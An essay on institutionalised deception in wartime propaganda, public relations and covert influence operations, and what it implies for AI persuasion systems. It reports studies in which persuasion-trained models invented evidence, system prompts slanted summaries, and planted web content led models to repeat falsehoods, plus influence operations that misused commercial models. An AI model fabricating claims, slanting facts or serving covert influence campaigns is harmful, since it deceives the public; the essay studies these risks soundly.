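# Institutionalised deception in wartime propaganda and public relations, and what it suggests about AI systems built to persuade

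## Propaganda, public relations and AI persuaders: definitions and background

Institutionalised deception is when an organisation misleads an audience as part of its regular work, with assigned roles, procedures and funding, unlike an ordinary lie, which is one person's act. In the twentieth century, governments built such organisations to fight wars, and public relations firms and advertisers built their own to serve paying clients. Much of what they put out was true, and a good part of it appeared under the sponsor's own name. The deceptive part is newly relevant because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write persuasive text on request, and the old organisations left long records of how they worked and what they depended on.

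The word propaganda comes from the name of a body of cardinals that the Vatican set up in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. Scholars have never agreed on a definition. Jowett and O'Donnell, in *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*, call it a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do, so that the response serves the propagandist. It is systematic in that organisations such as governments and corporations set up departments for the purpose. Under this definition, propaganda need not be false. The historian Kenneth Osgood writes in an encyclopedia article, *Propaganda*, that many specialists think it works best when it rests on fact.

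Advertisers buy space or airtime for the sponsor's message, which the audience can usually recognise as an advertisement. In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928), a founder of public relations, described the "public relations counsel" as an adviser who studies the client and the public, may change what the client does, and then arranges events that editors will report as news. In his example, the old salesman repeats "eat more bacon" in full-page advertisements, while the new one asks who influences what people eat and suggests to physicians that they say in public that bacon is wholesome. Neither trade is clearly separate from propaganda. Jowett and O'Donnell count advertising campaigns as a form of systematic propaganda, and Bernays willingly used the word for his own work.

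### White, gray and black propaganda

Suppose country A is at war with country B and wants B's dockworkers to stop loading warships. A crane has fallen in one of B's ports and killed three men. If A's national radio reports the accident under its own name, that is white propaganda. If A's agents print the same report in a pamphlet with no publisher's name, or secretly pay a neutral newspaper to run it, it is gray, because the dockworkers do not know who is behind it. If the agents print it on forged letterhead from the dockworkers' own union, it is black, because the dockworkers wrongly believe it comes from their union. King's Collections' *Modern propaganda* gives British examples from the Second World War, with BBC broadcasts and air force leaflets as white propaganda and forged German military orders as black.

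Osgood's scheme classifies propaganda only by its source. Jowett and O'Donnell combine source and accuracy, so that white propaganda tends to be accurate, black propaganda spreads lies, and gray propaganda falls between them, with its accuracy uncertain. If A's radio openly identifies itself but reports thirty dead when there were three, the report is white under Osgood's scheme and gray under theirs. They classify the Voice of America's 1961 denial that the United States had a hand in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as gray, although the station's owner was no secret. A true report issued under a forged letterhead doesn't fit easily into their scheme. Sorting by source alone is clearer because it separates who is speaking from whether the claim is true, and an AI system can mislead about either while being accurate about the other.

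Other terms describe ways of hiding a sponsor. A front organisation appears independent, but a concealed sponsor creates, funds or directs it. Astroturfing presents paid or directed messages as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion, and it usually conceals its origin, its sponsor or the coordination.

### Lies, misleading truths and fabrications

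A lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. This is the standard definition quoted in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). If A's announcer knows that three men died and announces thirty, he lies. A misleading truth is an accurate statement that a speaker chooses or arranges so that the audience draws a false conclusion. Researchers call this paltering. A's radio might report the three deaths correctly but omit that the port had gone twenty years without a fatal accident, so that the dockworkers conclude that the cranes are unsafe. A fabrication is invented content presented as fact, such as a letter from an eyewitness who never existed.

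Lies and fabrications overlap, but a flat denial can be a lie without inventing anything, and a person who passes on a fabrication they believe is not lying. This distinction hardly mattered inside a propaganda office, where someone had to invent a fake letter and therefore knew it was false. It matters a good deal with software that can produce the letter by itself.

### The organisations

| Began | Organisation | Who stood behind it | Work |
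|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Parker and Lee, New York | Ivy Lee, a former newspaper reporter, and George Parker | Publicity for business; Lee later advised railroads and the Rockefeller family |
| 1914 | Wellington House, London | British government, in secret | Books, pamphlets and news for neutral countries, above all the United States |
| 1917 | Committee on Public Information | US government, under the journalist George Creel | Support for the war at home, and propaganda in more than thirty countries |
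| 1919 | Edward Bernays's office, New York | Edward Bernays | Public relations for companies and causes |
| 1927 | John Hill's firm in Cleveland, from 1933 Hill and Knowlton | John Hill, later with Don Knowlton | Public relations for industry, including steel and, from 1953, tobacco |
| 1941 | Political Warfare Executive | British Foreign Office, under a cover name | Leaflets, rumours, forgeries and radio stations that posed as German |
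| 1948 | Information Research Department | British Foreign Office | Anti-communist material for journalists and politicians to use without naming its origin |
| 1950 | Radio Free Europe | US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), behind an apparently private committee | Broadcasts by exiles to Eastern Europe |

The wartime bodies were temporary. Congress abolished the Committee on Public Information in June 1919, partly because it feared the president would use the committee for his own political ends, and the Political Warfare Executive closed in 1945. According to Osgood, the Cold War made propaganda a permanent instrument of American foreign policy. Historians disagree about how tightly its sponsors controlled it. Jowett and O'Donnell write that the CIA controlled Radio Free Europe, while Osgood calls the agency's hold over the broadcasts fairly loose.

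Commercial public relations continued in peacetime and employed some of the wartime propaganda staff. *Edward L. Bernays* (dusan, 2012), a note on the archive site Monoskop, recounts that Bernays had worked for the Committee on Public Information. Carl Byoir, the committee's associate chairman, later founded one of the larger American public relations firms. Bernays wrote in 1928 that "the astounding success of propaganda during the war" had opened the eyes of "the intelligent few" to what they might do in peacetime. He was impressed by how the government and the patriotic societies had won over the "key men" of every group, so that members of lodges, churches and trade associations heard the message from people they already trusted.

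His peacetime cases follow the same plan. When American velvet manufacturers faced ruin because velvet had gone out of fashion, a go-between in Paris got the leading dressmakers to use it and arranged for a countess or a duchess to wear the result. American fashion reporters then reported the trend as news. People also moved from business into government. C. D. Jackson, an executive of the magazine company Time-Life, became President Eisenhower's first special assistant for psychological warfare.

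Public relations predates the war, however. Ivy Lee and George Parker opened their short-lived firm twelve years before the United States entered the fighting, and Bernays himself traced the profession to the insurance scandals of the early 1900s. His book also advertises his own services, so he had every reason to make the wartime success sound astounding. Its account of the profession's ethics calls for similar caution. Bernays insisted that the counsel's business "is not to fool or hoodwink the public", and that the material he sends to editors carries a label naming its source. The velvet manufacturers did support their fashion service openly, but the editor saw the label and the customer who bought a velvet hat because a duchess had worn one did not. On the page after his promise of candour, Bernays asked whether it was possible to control the masses "without their knowing it", and answered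 that it was, within limits.

### Two senses of deception

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper on the study of AI systems' inner workings, gives the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone else to have a false belief, so misleading someone by accident does not count.

Much research on AI uses "deception" in another sense, defined only by its effect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count as deceptive any output that systematically leads people into false beliefs or keeps them there, whatever produced it. This includes an error that recurs predictably but not a single slip. American advertising law similarly asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

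Writers who define deception without reference to the machine's state of mind still disagree about what counts. *AI Deception* (2025) requires that the false belief benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) includes true but misleading statements and excludes hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that an AI system produces without grounds. Shi and colleagues include hallucinations, as do Jones and Bergen, who concede that "misleading output" might be a better name for them.

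In a propaganda office, the two senses usually applied together. The typist might not have known that the letter was a forgery, but the person who ordered it did. With a machine, there may be no such person. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and keeps quiet. This looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the program was aimed at producing one. He compares some AI behaviour to a person reading out a misleading script, who deceives the listener by following a plan already in the script. These comparisons do not cover every case, however. In some of his tests on two families of AI models, what the recipient knew changed how strongly the system favoured a false answer.

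Shi and colleagues give three possible reasons why an AI system might falsely say, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The system may lack the facts and fill in something plausible, it may have learned in training to agree with the user, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Better training signals can address the first two causes, but an objective that rewards deception needs to be constrained. The cause makes no difference to the person who buys the supplement, which is the best argument for defining deception by its effect when the aim is to protect an audience. Intent still matters for assigning blame, but it may lie with the company rather than the software, as when a company learns that its system predictably misleads customers and leaves it running.

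### What an AI persuader consists of

A large language model is an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes replies by making these predictions one after another. Post-training is further training that shapes the model's behaviour, such as answering questions and declining certain requests. A reward model is a second model that scores candidate replies. In persuasion research, it scores them by how far each is likely to change a person's opinion. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the person chatting with it usually does not see. The provider makes and serves the model. The operator deploys it for some purpose and typically writes the system prompt.

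Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used post-training, reward models and persuasion instructions in experiments with 76,977 British adults. They measured the effect in percentage points, as the average shift in agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. For real influence operations, which have no control group, analysts often use the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

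A system prompt can slant a model's reply without mentioning deception. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. One system prompt asked for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gave the model a role in an institution and stated what the institution wanted, such as higher enrolment. The facts and the request stayed the same. Across 12 model configurations, the replies kept about 99 per cent of the facts on both sides under either prompt, but the order and wording changed. Under the institutional prompt, favourable facts came before unfavourable ones in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, and the descriptions leaned towards the institution's goal in every configuration. The paper illustrates such wording with a maximum cost of $8,900 that becomes "just $8,900".

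These are mild forms of misleading truths. The scenarios were artificial and another model judged the wording, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. But a check for false or missing facts would catch very little of this, and researchers have mostly built such checks. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 tests of deceptive AI output and found that all 50 covered fabrication, while only three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

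### Three routes to a deceptive output

The simplest way for an AI system to become involved in deception is for someone to order it, as when a campaign manager tells a model to write fifty letters from voters who do not exist and the model complies. Shkolnikov attributes the deceptive aim in such a case to the person, unless the model itself selects misleading statements for their expected effect. The institutional prompts in JANUS are a borderline case because they required an outcome but did not specify how to achieve it.

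Training an AI system to persuade can make it deceive even when nobody has told it to. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to play the prosecutor in 1,121 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence to argue from. A larger model played the juror and, after each of three exchanges, rated its belief in conviction from 0 to 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the training rewarded the prosecutor only for raising that rating. Against a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. The invention also spread to two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving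 nutrition advice. Honest logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish it from invention.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether the claims they had invented were true. The models identified some as false but judged others true, and versions from later in the training were worse at spotting the same false claims. A single training run therefore produced some claims that the model made even though it could identify them as false, which come closer to the intent sense, and others that only the effect sense covers. The juror was a machine, and people may be harder to persuade or quicker to object. Hackenburg and colleagues tested people and found that the methods that made their models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

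Deception can also come from someone other than the provider or the operator. Models repeat errors in the material they learn from or look up, and Shkolnikov notes that a model can reproduce a mistake from Wikipedia without any deceitful aim. Someone who wants a falsehood repeated can exploit this by publishing it where models will find it. That person clearly intends to deceive, but the provider and the operator may both be unaware of the planted material.

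### When an old mechanism carries over

An AI deployment can be compared with an older mechanism of deception by identifying what the mechanism needed in order to work and checking whether the deployment supplies it. If every requirement is present, AI reproduces the mechanism. If something else takes the place of a requirement, AI has changed the mechanism. If a requirement is missing and nothing replaces it, AI lacks the mechanism. Surface resemblance, such as that between a forged letter from 1943 and an AI-written one, is weak evidence that the same mechanism is at work.

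Before Pearl Harbor, British intelligence in New York wanted its stories on the American radio station WRUL, whose rules barred material that had not yet appeared in the American press. According to Jowett and O'Donnell, the British office placed its stories in friendly newspapers and then quoted the newspapers on the air. The method needed editors willing to print the stories, a broadcaster that accepted print as sufficient support, and listeners who could not tell that both versions came from the same source. On the web, a propagandist can publish a page without an editor, and an AI model that searches the web and repeats what it finds can take the broadcaster's place. Users may or may not recognise the story's origin, depending on whether the reply shows its sources and whether anyone traces them back.

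## Hiding who is speaking

When British intelligence reached WRUL's listeners through friendly newspapers, it used a short version of an arrangement that governments relied on for decades afterwards. In a longer version, using the earlier example of the dockworkers, country A's foreign ministry gives money to a charitable foundation. The foundation makes what looks like an ordinary grant to a new body, the Harbour Safety Committee, chaired by a respected retired engineer. The committee sends a report on crane accidents to a newspaper in country B, which runs a story naming the committee as its source. A rival newspaper and the union's bulletin then repeat the story.

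A dockworker who traces the bulletin will find the newspaper, then the committee, then an engineer who sincerely believes the cranes are dangerous. The ministry stays hidden because it only paid a private foundation. Very few people in the chain have to lie, but the ministry needs money it can spend without publishing accounts, respected people willing to lend their names, and outlets that dockworkers already read.

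### Radio Free Europe and the Crusade for Freedom

Officials gave the CIA the job of covert propaganda partly because it controlled funds that it could spend without asking Congress for a new appropriation, according to *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history released in 2025. The diplomat George Kennan wanted a way to organise exiles from Eastern Europe. In 1949, the agency's covert action office created the National Committee for a Free Europe, which was on paper a private body in New York. The committee launched Radio Free Europe the following year.

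Front organisations dated back to at least the 1920s, when the German communist Willi Münzenberg built groups that attracted Western liberals while taking direction from Moscow. He called them "innocents' clubs". The US government had avoided the method, and in early 1949 Ruddock, the deputy head of the covert action office, explained why. The government's support would probably leak, prominent people did not want to join a façade, and those who did join might be hard to control. His solution was to put several organisational and financial layers between the government and the committee, and to recruit well-known citizens who already agreed with American policy. The recruits included the lawyer Allen Dulles, who later ran the CIA.

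Because these people wanted roughly what Washington wanted, the agency seldom needed to give them orders, which helps explain why historians disagree about how tightly it controlled the station. The CIA did keep control of the budget. The Wilson Center's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, an annotated list of declassified documents, describes a 1949 agreement that made the committee autonomous "with due regard for the source of its funds". A 1952 agreement on how the CIA would approve the committee's budgets referred to the CIA as "Sponsor" and to the committee as "Fund".

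The Crusade for Freedom, a national fund-raising campaign launched in 1950, gave the public an explanation of how a private broadcaster could afford powerful transmitters. Volunteers asked Americans to sign a "Freedom Scroll" and donate. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 16 million people responded in the first year and gave $1,317,000, about eight cents each. General Eisenhower promised that the stations would have "the clearest, simplest charter in the world: tell the truth", as the National Security Archive recounts. In a 1951 television commercial, the actor Ronald Reagan told viewers that their contributions had built a 135,000-watt transmitter in West Germany.

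GAO's *U.S. Government Monies Provided To Radio Free Europe And Radio Liberty* (1972), an audit for the Senate, found that the committee had received $306.8 million from the government by June 1971. Public fund-raising had brought in about $46 million, roughly 13 per cent of its income. The government had also given the fund-raising organisation about $16.5 million for running costs. According to Cold War Radio Museum's *Radio Free Europe Fundraising During the Cold War*, Sig Mickelson, a former president of the station's parent body, put the campaign's total receipts at about $50 million and its costs at about $20 million. The two sets of figures are consistent if the government's grants covered most of those costs, in which case taxpayers unknowingly paid for most of the appeals as well as most of the broadcasting.

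Officials discussed this frankly among themselves. In *Memorandum From the Director of Planning, Office of Plans*, Anderson told Edward R. Murrow, the former broadcaster who headed the US Information Agency, that the Crusade's income from "contributions" in the 1961 fiscal year was $15.2 million, of which the general public gave $1.8 million. Anderson nevertheless thought the station's publicity was "as honest as it can be within its charter", because it said little about being a private venture and stressed that the public contributed. That claim was true but misleading, since it encouraged donors to believe that they were keeping the station on the air. The Kuwaiti government later backed Citizens for a Free Kuwait in a similar way.

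At a meeting in January 1952, Edward Barrett of the State Department recalled that officials had set up the Crusade "primarily as a cover" for government support, according to *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2026), a post on the history blog Cold War Vignettes. He worried that it had become too successful. If private citizens seemed able to pay for broadcasts to Eastern Europe, Congress might ask why it should fund the official Voice of America. Barrett wanted only enough campaigning to provide the minimum cover. The blog reports that the CIA's representatives had agreed two months earlier to a quieter campaign, but the Wilson Center notes that Dulles rejected the idea in a handwritten comment.

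The cover was useful in diplomacy. When Czechoslovakia and Hungary protested about balloons carrying leaflets across their borders, the State Department replied that a private organisation was responsible. The station could also be blunter than an official one. Listeners in Eastern Europe were probably less deceived than American donors. The Cold War Radio Museum, whose editor briefly headed the station's modern successor, maintains that most listeners assumed the US government was behind the broadcasts. The CIA funded the station until June 1971, four years after press reports revealed its role.

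### The Information Research Department

Radio Free Europe was also a client of Britain's Information Research Department, which hid its government's role more cheaply, mostly by using other people's outlets instead of building its own. The department's staff took intelligence reports, removed whatever might reveal a secret source, and passed the rest to trusted press contacts, whose newspapers printed it without mentioning the Foreign Office. A Foreign Office memorandum of May 1949, quoted in Grey Dynamics' *The Information Research Department*, recommended having one's ideas "carried for you by the local newspapers" with no sign of their official origin.

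Cormac's *Techniques of Covert Propaganda* reproduces a top-secret brief that British officials prepared for talks with the Americans in June 1960. The brief lists the department's outlets for unattributable material. In Britain, these included editors, journalists, academics and a panel of people who wrote letters on chosen subjects. Embassy staff had similar contacts abroad, some of whom received payment. Britain also secretly owned or partly controlled some newspapers, such as the *Gulf Times*, but the officials considered this a last resort because it was expensive and complicated. They found small news agencies more useful, including the Arab News Agency, which could not compete with Reuters but could supply background material that Reuters did not carry.

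One outlet was the *Bulletin of International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations*. The committee was "notional", meaning it existed only in name. British officials had invented it to expose communist front organisations, and they judged the device "remarkably successful".

In *Covert Operations*, Cobain (2026) describes articles that the department planted in newspapers across Africa. The department also aimed some of its work at the British public. According to Declassified UK, its Home Desk collected information on people it considered subversive, including the historian Eric Hobsbawm and trade union leaders, and passed it to trusted contacts.

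This method worked only if editors thought the material worth printing, and a contact whom the department embarrassed with a bad story might not take another. It also needed a large staff, which grew from 227 in 1960 to 362 in 1965. In return, the department benefited from reputations that it could not have built for itself. A reader in Lagos or Karachi who trusted his newspaper had no particular reason to distrust an unsigned article in it.

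### Contractors in Iraq and the Philippines

During the Iraq war, the American military used a contractor to place stories covertly in Iraqi newspapers. Mazzetti and Daragahi (2005) described the procedure in *U.S. Military Covertly Pays to Run Stories in Iraqi Press*, an investigation for the *Los Angeles Times*. Soldiers who specialised in "information operations" wrote the articles. The Lincoln Group, a small Washington firm under contract to the Pentagon, helped to translate them into Arabic and place them in Baghdad newspapers. Its Iraqi staff or subcontractors sometimes posed as freelance reporters or advertising executives when they delivered the stories. The newspapers took payment and ran dozens of the stories, many as ordinary news.

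Officials told the reporters that the articles were basically factual but gave only one side. Editors could also be deceived about the articles' origin, which had not usually happened with the Information Research Department's material. An editor at the newspaper *Al Mada* said he would have charged much more if he had known the American government was paying.

In *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, a Reuters investigation, Bing and Schectman (2024) found that the US military bypassed editors in the Philippines by running fake social media accounts. From 2020 to mid-2021, it used them to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and, later, the Sinovac vaccine. The reporters identified at least 300 accounts on X (then Twitter) that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts appeared to belong to Filipinos, and many used a Tagalog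 slogan meaning "China is the virus". The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where the military used fake accounts to tell Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. General Dynamics IT, a large defence contractor, worked on the campaign.

The Iraqi articles were gray propaganda. The Philippine accounts were astroturfing and also black propaganda, like the broadcasts of Soldatensender Calais, a British wartime station that posed as German. The Pentagon did not have to win over an engineer, a committee or an editor, because it could invent people to speak for it. But the invented Filipinos started with no reputation or followers, and someone still had to write the posts for each account.

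### Three operations that used an AI model

A large language model can do that writing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Three of the operations closely resemble the cases above. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it cannot track most material after it leaves its service. The cases therefore show what operators have tried but are poor evidence of how common such operations are.

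The first operator was LKM, a French digital advertising agency. It ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original, and others were real journalists' reports that the model had rewritten with a political slant. The bylines named reporters who did not exist. The network sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests that LKM was selling a service and had no cause of its own.

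Anthropic could not establish who the customers were. It found 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported that country's government in its conflict with Rwanda, but no evidence that any government had directed the work. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes. The story in the crane example gained credibility when a rival newspaper chose to repeat it, whereas a single operator ran all of these sites.

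BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, built the platform aimed at Malaysian voters and sold access to it. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and a news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, such as Sputnik and Xinhua, removed references to their origin, and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting. Such an article may be accurate in every sentence and deceive the reader only about who is speaking. Anthropic attributes the platform to the company, not to Russia or China, so Xinhua may not have asked for its name to be removed or known that it was.

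The third case involved three Iranian state institutions working for themselves: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff used the model to write posts that appeared to come from foreign writers or independent news sources, and hashtag campaigns that appeared to come from ordinary citizens. One user described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director". The regional office used dozens of activists to turn the security services' public bulletins into posts by personas with no visible link to those services. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation also attributed false claims to the research institutes Brookings, RAND and CSIS. This is closer to forging a letterhead than to setting up a front organisation, because the institutes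 are real and had not made the claims.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar division between client and contractor. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as ordinary Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills, which they posted with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI depends on data centres and so has a stake in this debate, but it acknowledged that the operation exploited existing public concerns.

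In all of these cases, people still arranged the money and chose what to conceal. The contracts resembled those between the Pentagon and the Lincoln Group. The model mainly did work that had previously depended on writers and translators. LKM ran its sites in some 20 languages from one account with Anthropic, and the Iranian institutions used the model for plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

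Propaganda that hides its source needs an outlet with a reputation, and AI has not supplied one. The Information Research Department borrowed the standing of real newspapers, and Radio Free Europe spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars building an audience. LKM's invented newsrooms looked like local news but had few readers, and most of the articles that Anthropic found drew little visible response. An operator who already controls a trusted outlet, or can pay one, is in a much stronger position, because the outlet provides the audience and a model can replace the staff.

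### Does naming the source weaken the message?

Sponsors presumably hide their role because they think audiences take the source into account. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this assumption on college students. Each student read articles on four subjects. Everyone who read a given side of a question saw the same text, but half saw it attributed to a source they were likely to trust and half to one they were likely to distrust. For instance, an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

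Immediately afterwards, a net 23 per cent of students had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, and about 7 per cent when it was distrusted. On submarines, the figures were 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. On the future of cinemas, however, a film gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, so a prestigious name did not help with every subject.

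Hovland and Weiss asked the same questions again four weeks later. The trusted sources had lost about half of their effect on opinion, the distrusted sources had gained, and the two were now roughly level. Psychologists call the delayed gain the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument but stop connecting it with the person who made it. In *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the source after three weeks, and the difference between trusted and distrusted sources returned, which supports this explanation.

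The sleeper effect does not appear reliably. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the results of many experiments and found it mainly when the message was strong and people learned of the reason for distrust after reading it. Someone who reads a persuasive article today and learns tomorrow that a foreign ministry paid for it may discount it at first, then move back towards its conclusion over time. Sponsors should therefore be named before the message, and the name should be repeated.

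These were small studies of named sources, and none tested a front organisation. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation*, studied a case closer to the modern problem. They showed Americans a video containing election misinformation from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with or without a label identifying RT's government funding. The label reduced the video's effect when it was prominent enough for viewers to notice, but a small label of the kind platforms often used did little.

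Labels that say an AI wrote the text have had weaker and less consistent effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views shifted or how accurate they thought the message was.

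Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Among the 4,976 British and American participants, the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

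The disagreement may arise because people were judging different things. Readers cannot check a headline by thinking about it, so they have to rely on whoever reported it, but they can weigh the reasons in a policy argument without knowing who wrote them. If this is right, an AI label would protect readers better against invented news than against one-sided argument. It would also lower trust in accurate reporting that a newsroom had produced with AI's help.

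### Naming the sponsor and naming the machine

An AI label does not show who is behind a text. If LKM had marked all 8,913 articles as written by AI, a reader in Kinshasa would still not have known that a French advertising agency ran the site or that a client might have paid for the article. Audiences can also know the sponsor without knowing whether AI was used. Anthropic found an employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster using its model to write captions and scripts for live programmes. Viewers who know that the Russian state owns the channel already know something more useful about those scripts than whether a person or a model wrote them.

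An AI label would not have revealed anything about the older operations either, because people wrote Radio Free Europe's scripts, the Foreign Office's background articles and the Lincoln Group's stories from Baghdad. Their audiences did not know which government was paying. An AI label could even help a hidden sponsor if readers took it for full disclosure and looked no further, although none of these trials tested this.

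A machine's involvement does matter when people think they are dealing with a person. A reader who sees 250 comments on a story may take them for 250 people's opinions. Labelling each comment as AI-written would correct that impression, which naming the sponsor might not do. The same applies to a private conversation in which the other party seems to be a fellow citizen with her own experiences.

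A rule that requires AI labels is easier for a provider to follow than one that requires sponsors' names, because a provider can tell which texts its model produced but often cannot tell who is paying the operator. Anthropic's investigators could not identify LKM's customers even after examining the account. Only the operator and the client can reliably supply sponsors' names, and in these cases they had the strongest reason to withhold them.

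## Mixing accurate news with falsehood

People may believe a source they know to be hostile if it has usually been right. Suppose a radio station in country A accurately reports accidents in an enemy country's port for six months. The dockworkers can check these reports because they know the men who were hurt. The station then falsely announces that the port's insurer has secretly stopped paying the widows. The dockworkers cannot easily check this, so they judge it by the station's record, and the earlier accurate reports make the false one more believable.

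The method also requires someone at the station to know which reports are false. If the staff mistakenly report a man's death and he then turns up for work, the station loses credibility without any benefit.

### The BBC's reports of defeats

The BBC started its German Service in 1938, and Germans who listened to it during the war risked severe punishment. The University of Exeter's *BBC broadcast information about Britain’s military setbacks to win hearts and minds*, an account of Vike Plock's archival research, describes a policy of reporting even British defeats truthfully. The service wanted Germans to trust it before it tried to convince them that Nazi propaganda was false. It also expected listeners to conclude that a country that admitted defeats must be confident of winning. Almost all the newsreaders were British, because the BBC feared that known opponents of the Nazis would make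 the news seem partisan.

The two examples in that account are the sinking of 52 Norwegian ships and the loss of the French fleet at Toulon, neither of which was a British defeat. A lapse in the policy better shows the value of accuracy. Seul (2015) argues in *'Plain, unvarnished news'?* that British propagandists abandoned their standards of truth and objectivity during the Norwegian campaign of April 1940, and that the German Service temporarily lost credibility as a result.

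The Political Warfare Executive took charge of British propaganda to enemy and occupied countries in 1941. According to Streatfield's official history, *The Major Developments in Political Warfare Throughout the War, 1938-1945* (1949), which was originally top secret, the Executive's head, Robert Bruce Lockhart, tried to insist on accuracy, but many of his staff disagreed. The armed services encouraged them to exaggerate, and the German propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, seemed to be succeeding without such scruples.

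The executive also ran secret stations that could say things the BBC could not. British policy barred open broadcasts from attacking Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy government in France, but stations that pretended to operate inside France could attack him. After the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in 1943, only the secret stations could offer hope of milder terms. If listeners caught one of these stations lying, the BBC's reputation was safe unless they realised that both were British.

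### Sefton Delmer's radio stations

Sefton Delmer, who ran the secret German stations, was born in Berlin and had known Hitler and Goebbels as a reporter for the *Daily Express*. His first station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, went on the air in May 1941. Its speaker, "Der Chef" (the Chief), sounded like an old Prussian officer who was loyal to Hitler but despised the Nazi party. A Berliner who had left for Britain before the war played the part. The first broadcast referred to an earlier one that had never taken place (Rowen, 2003). Delmer later wrote that the audience would have "shrunk to zero" if it had seen where Der Chef recorded his talks (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine).

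His later stations relied more on news. Atlantiksender began broadcasting to German submarine crews in March 1943, and Soldatensender Calais followed that November. It was aimed at German troops in France, but its 500-kilowatt transmitter, ten times as powerful as American regulators allowed, also reached ordinary radios in Germany.

Some of the true material came from a teleprinter that a German journalist had left in London before the war, which supplied official German news as Berlin released it. The Admiralty and then the Air Ministry shared their intelligence with Delmer, although the War Office was less helpful. Hidden microphones in prisoner-of-war camps picked up gossip from captured submariners and showed Delmer's staff what prisoners believed. In November 1943, Goebbels wrote in his diary that the Calais station's broadcasts showed the English knew exactly what they had destroyed.

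The stations attracted listeners with good dance music, including jazz and songs by Marlene Dietrich, both of which the Nazis had banned. They also relayed Hitler's speeches, which submarine crews in parts of the Atlantic could not hear any other way. The genuine German material also gave listeners an excuse. If an officer walked in during a suspicious item, a soldier could say he had mistaken the station for German radio, and a minute later it would probably be carrying straight news again.

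Delmer called the accurate material "cover" and the harmful items "dirt". Writers quote his formula in slightly different orders, and Smithsonian Magazine gives it as "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt". One favourite story was that divisions in France that seemed too ready for combat would be sent to the Russian front. An ordinary soldier could not check this, and it gave him a reason to look less ready. Another was about a new American phosphorus shell that could supposedly penetrate anything.

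Delmer often told his staff that "we must never lie by accident". They could choose a deliberate lie for its effect and avoid anything listeners could see for themselves. A mistake might be about something listeners could see, or it might contradict a lie the station had already told. The rule therefore required more fact-checking than an honest station might do, since the staff had to establish the truth before deciding whether to lie.

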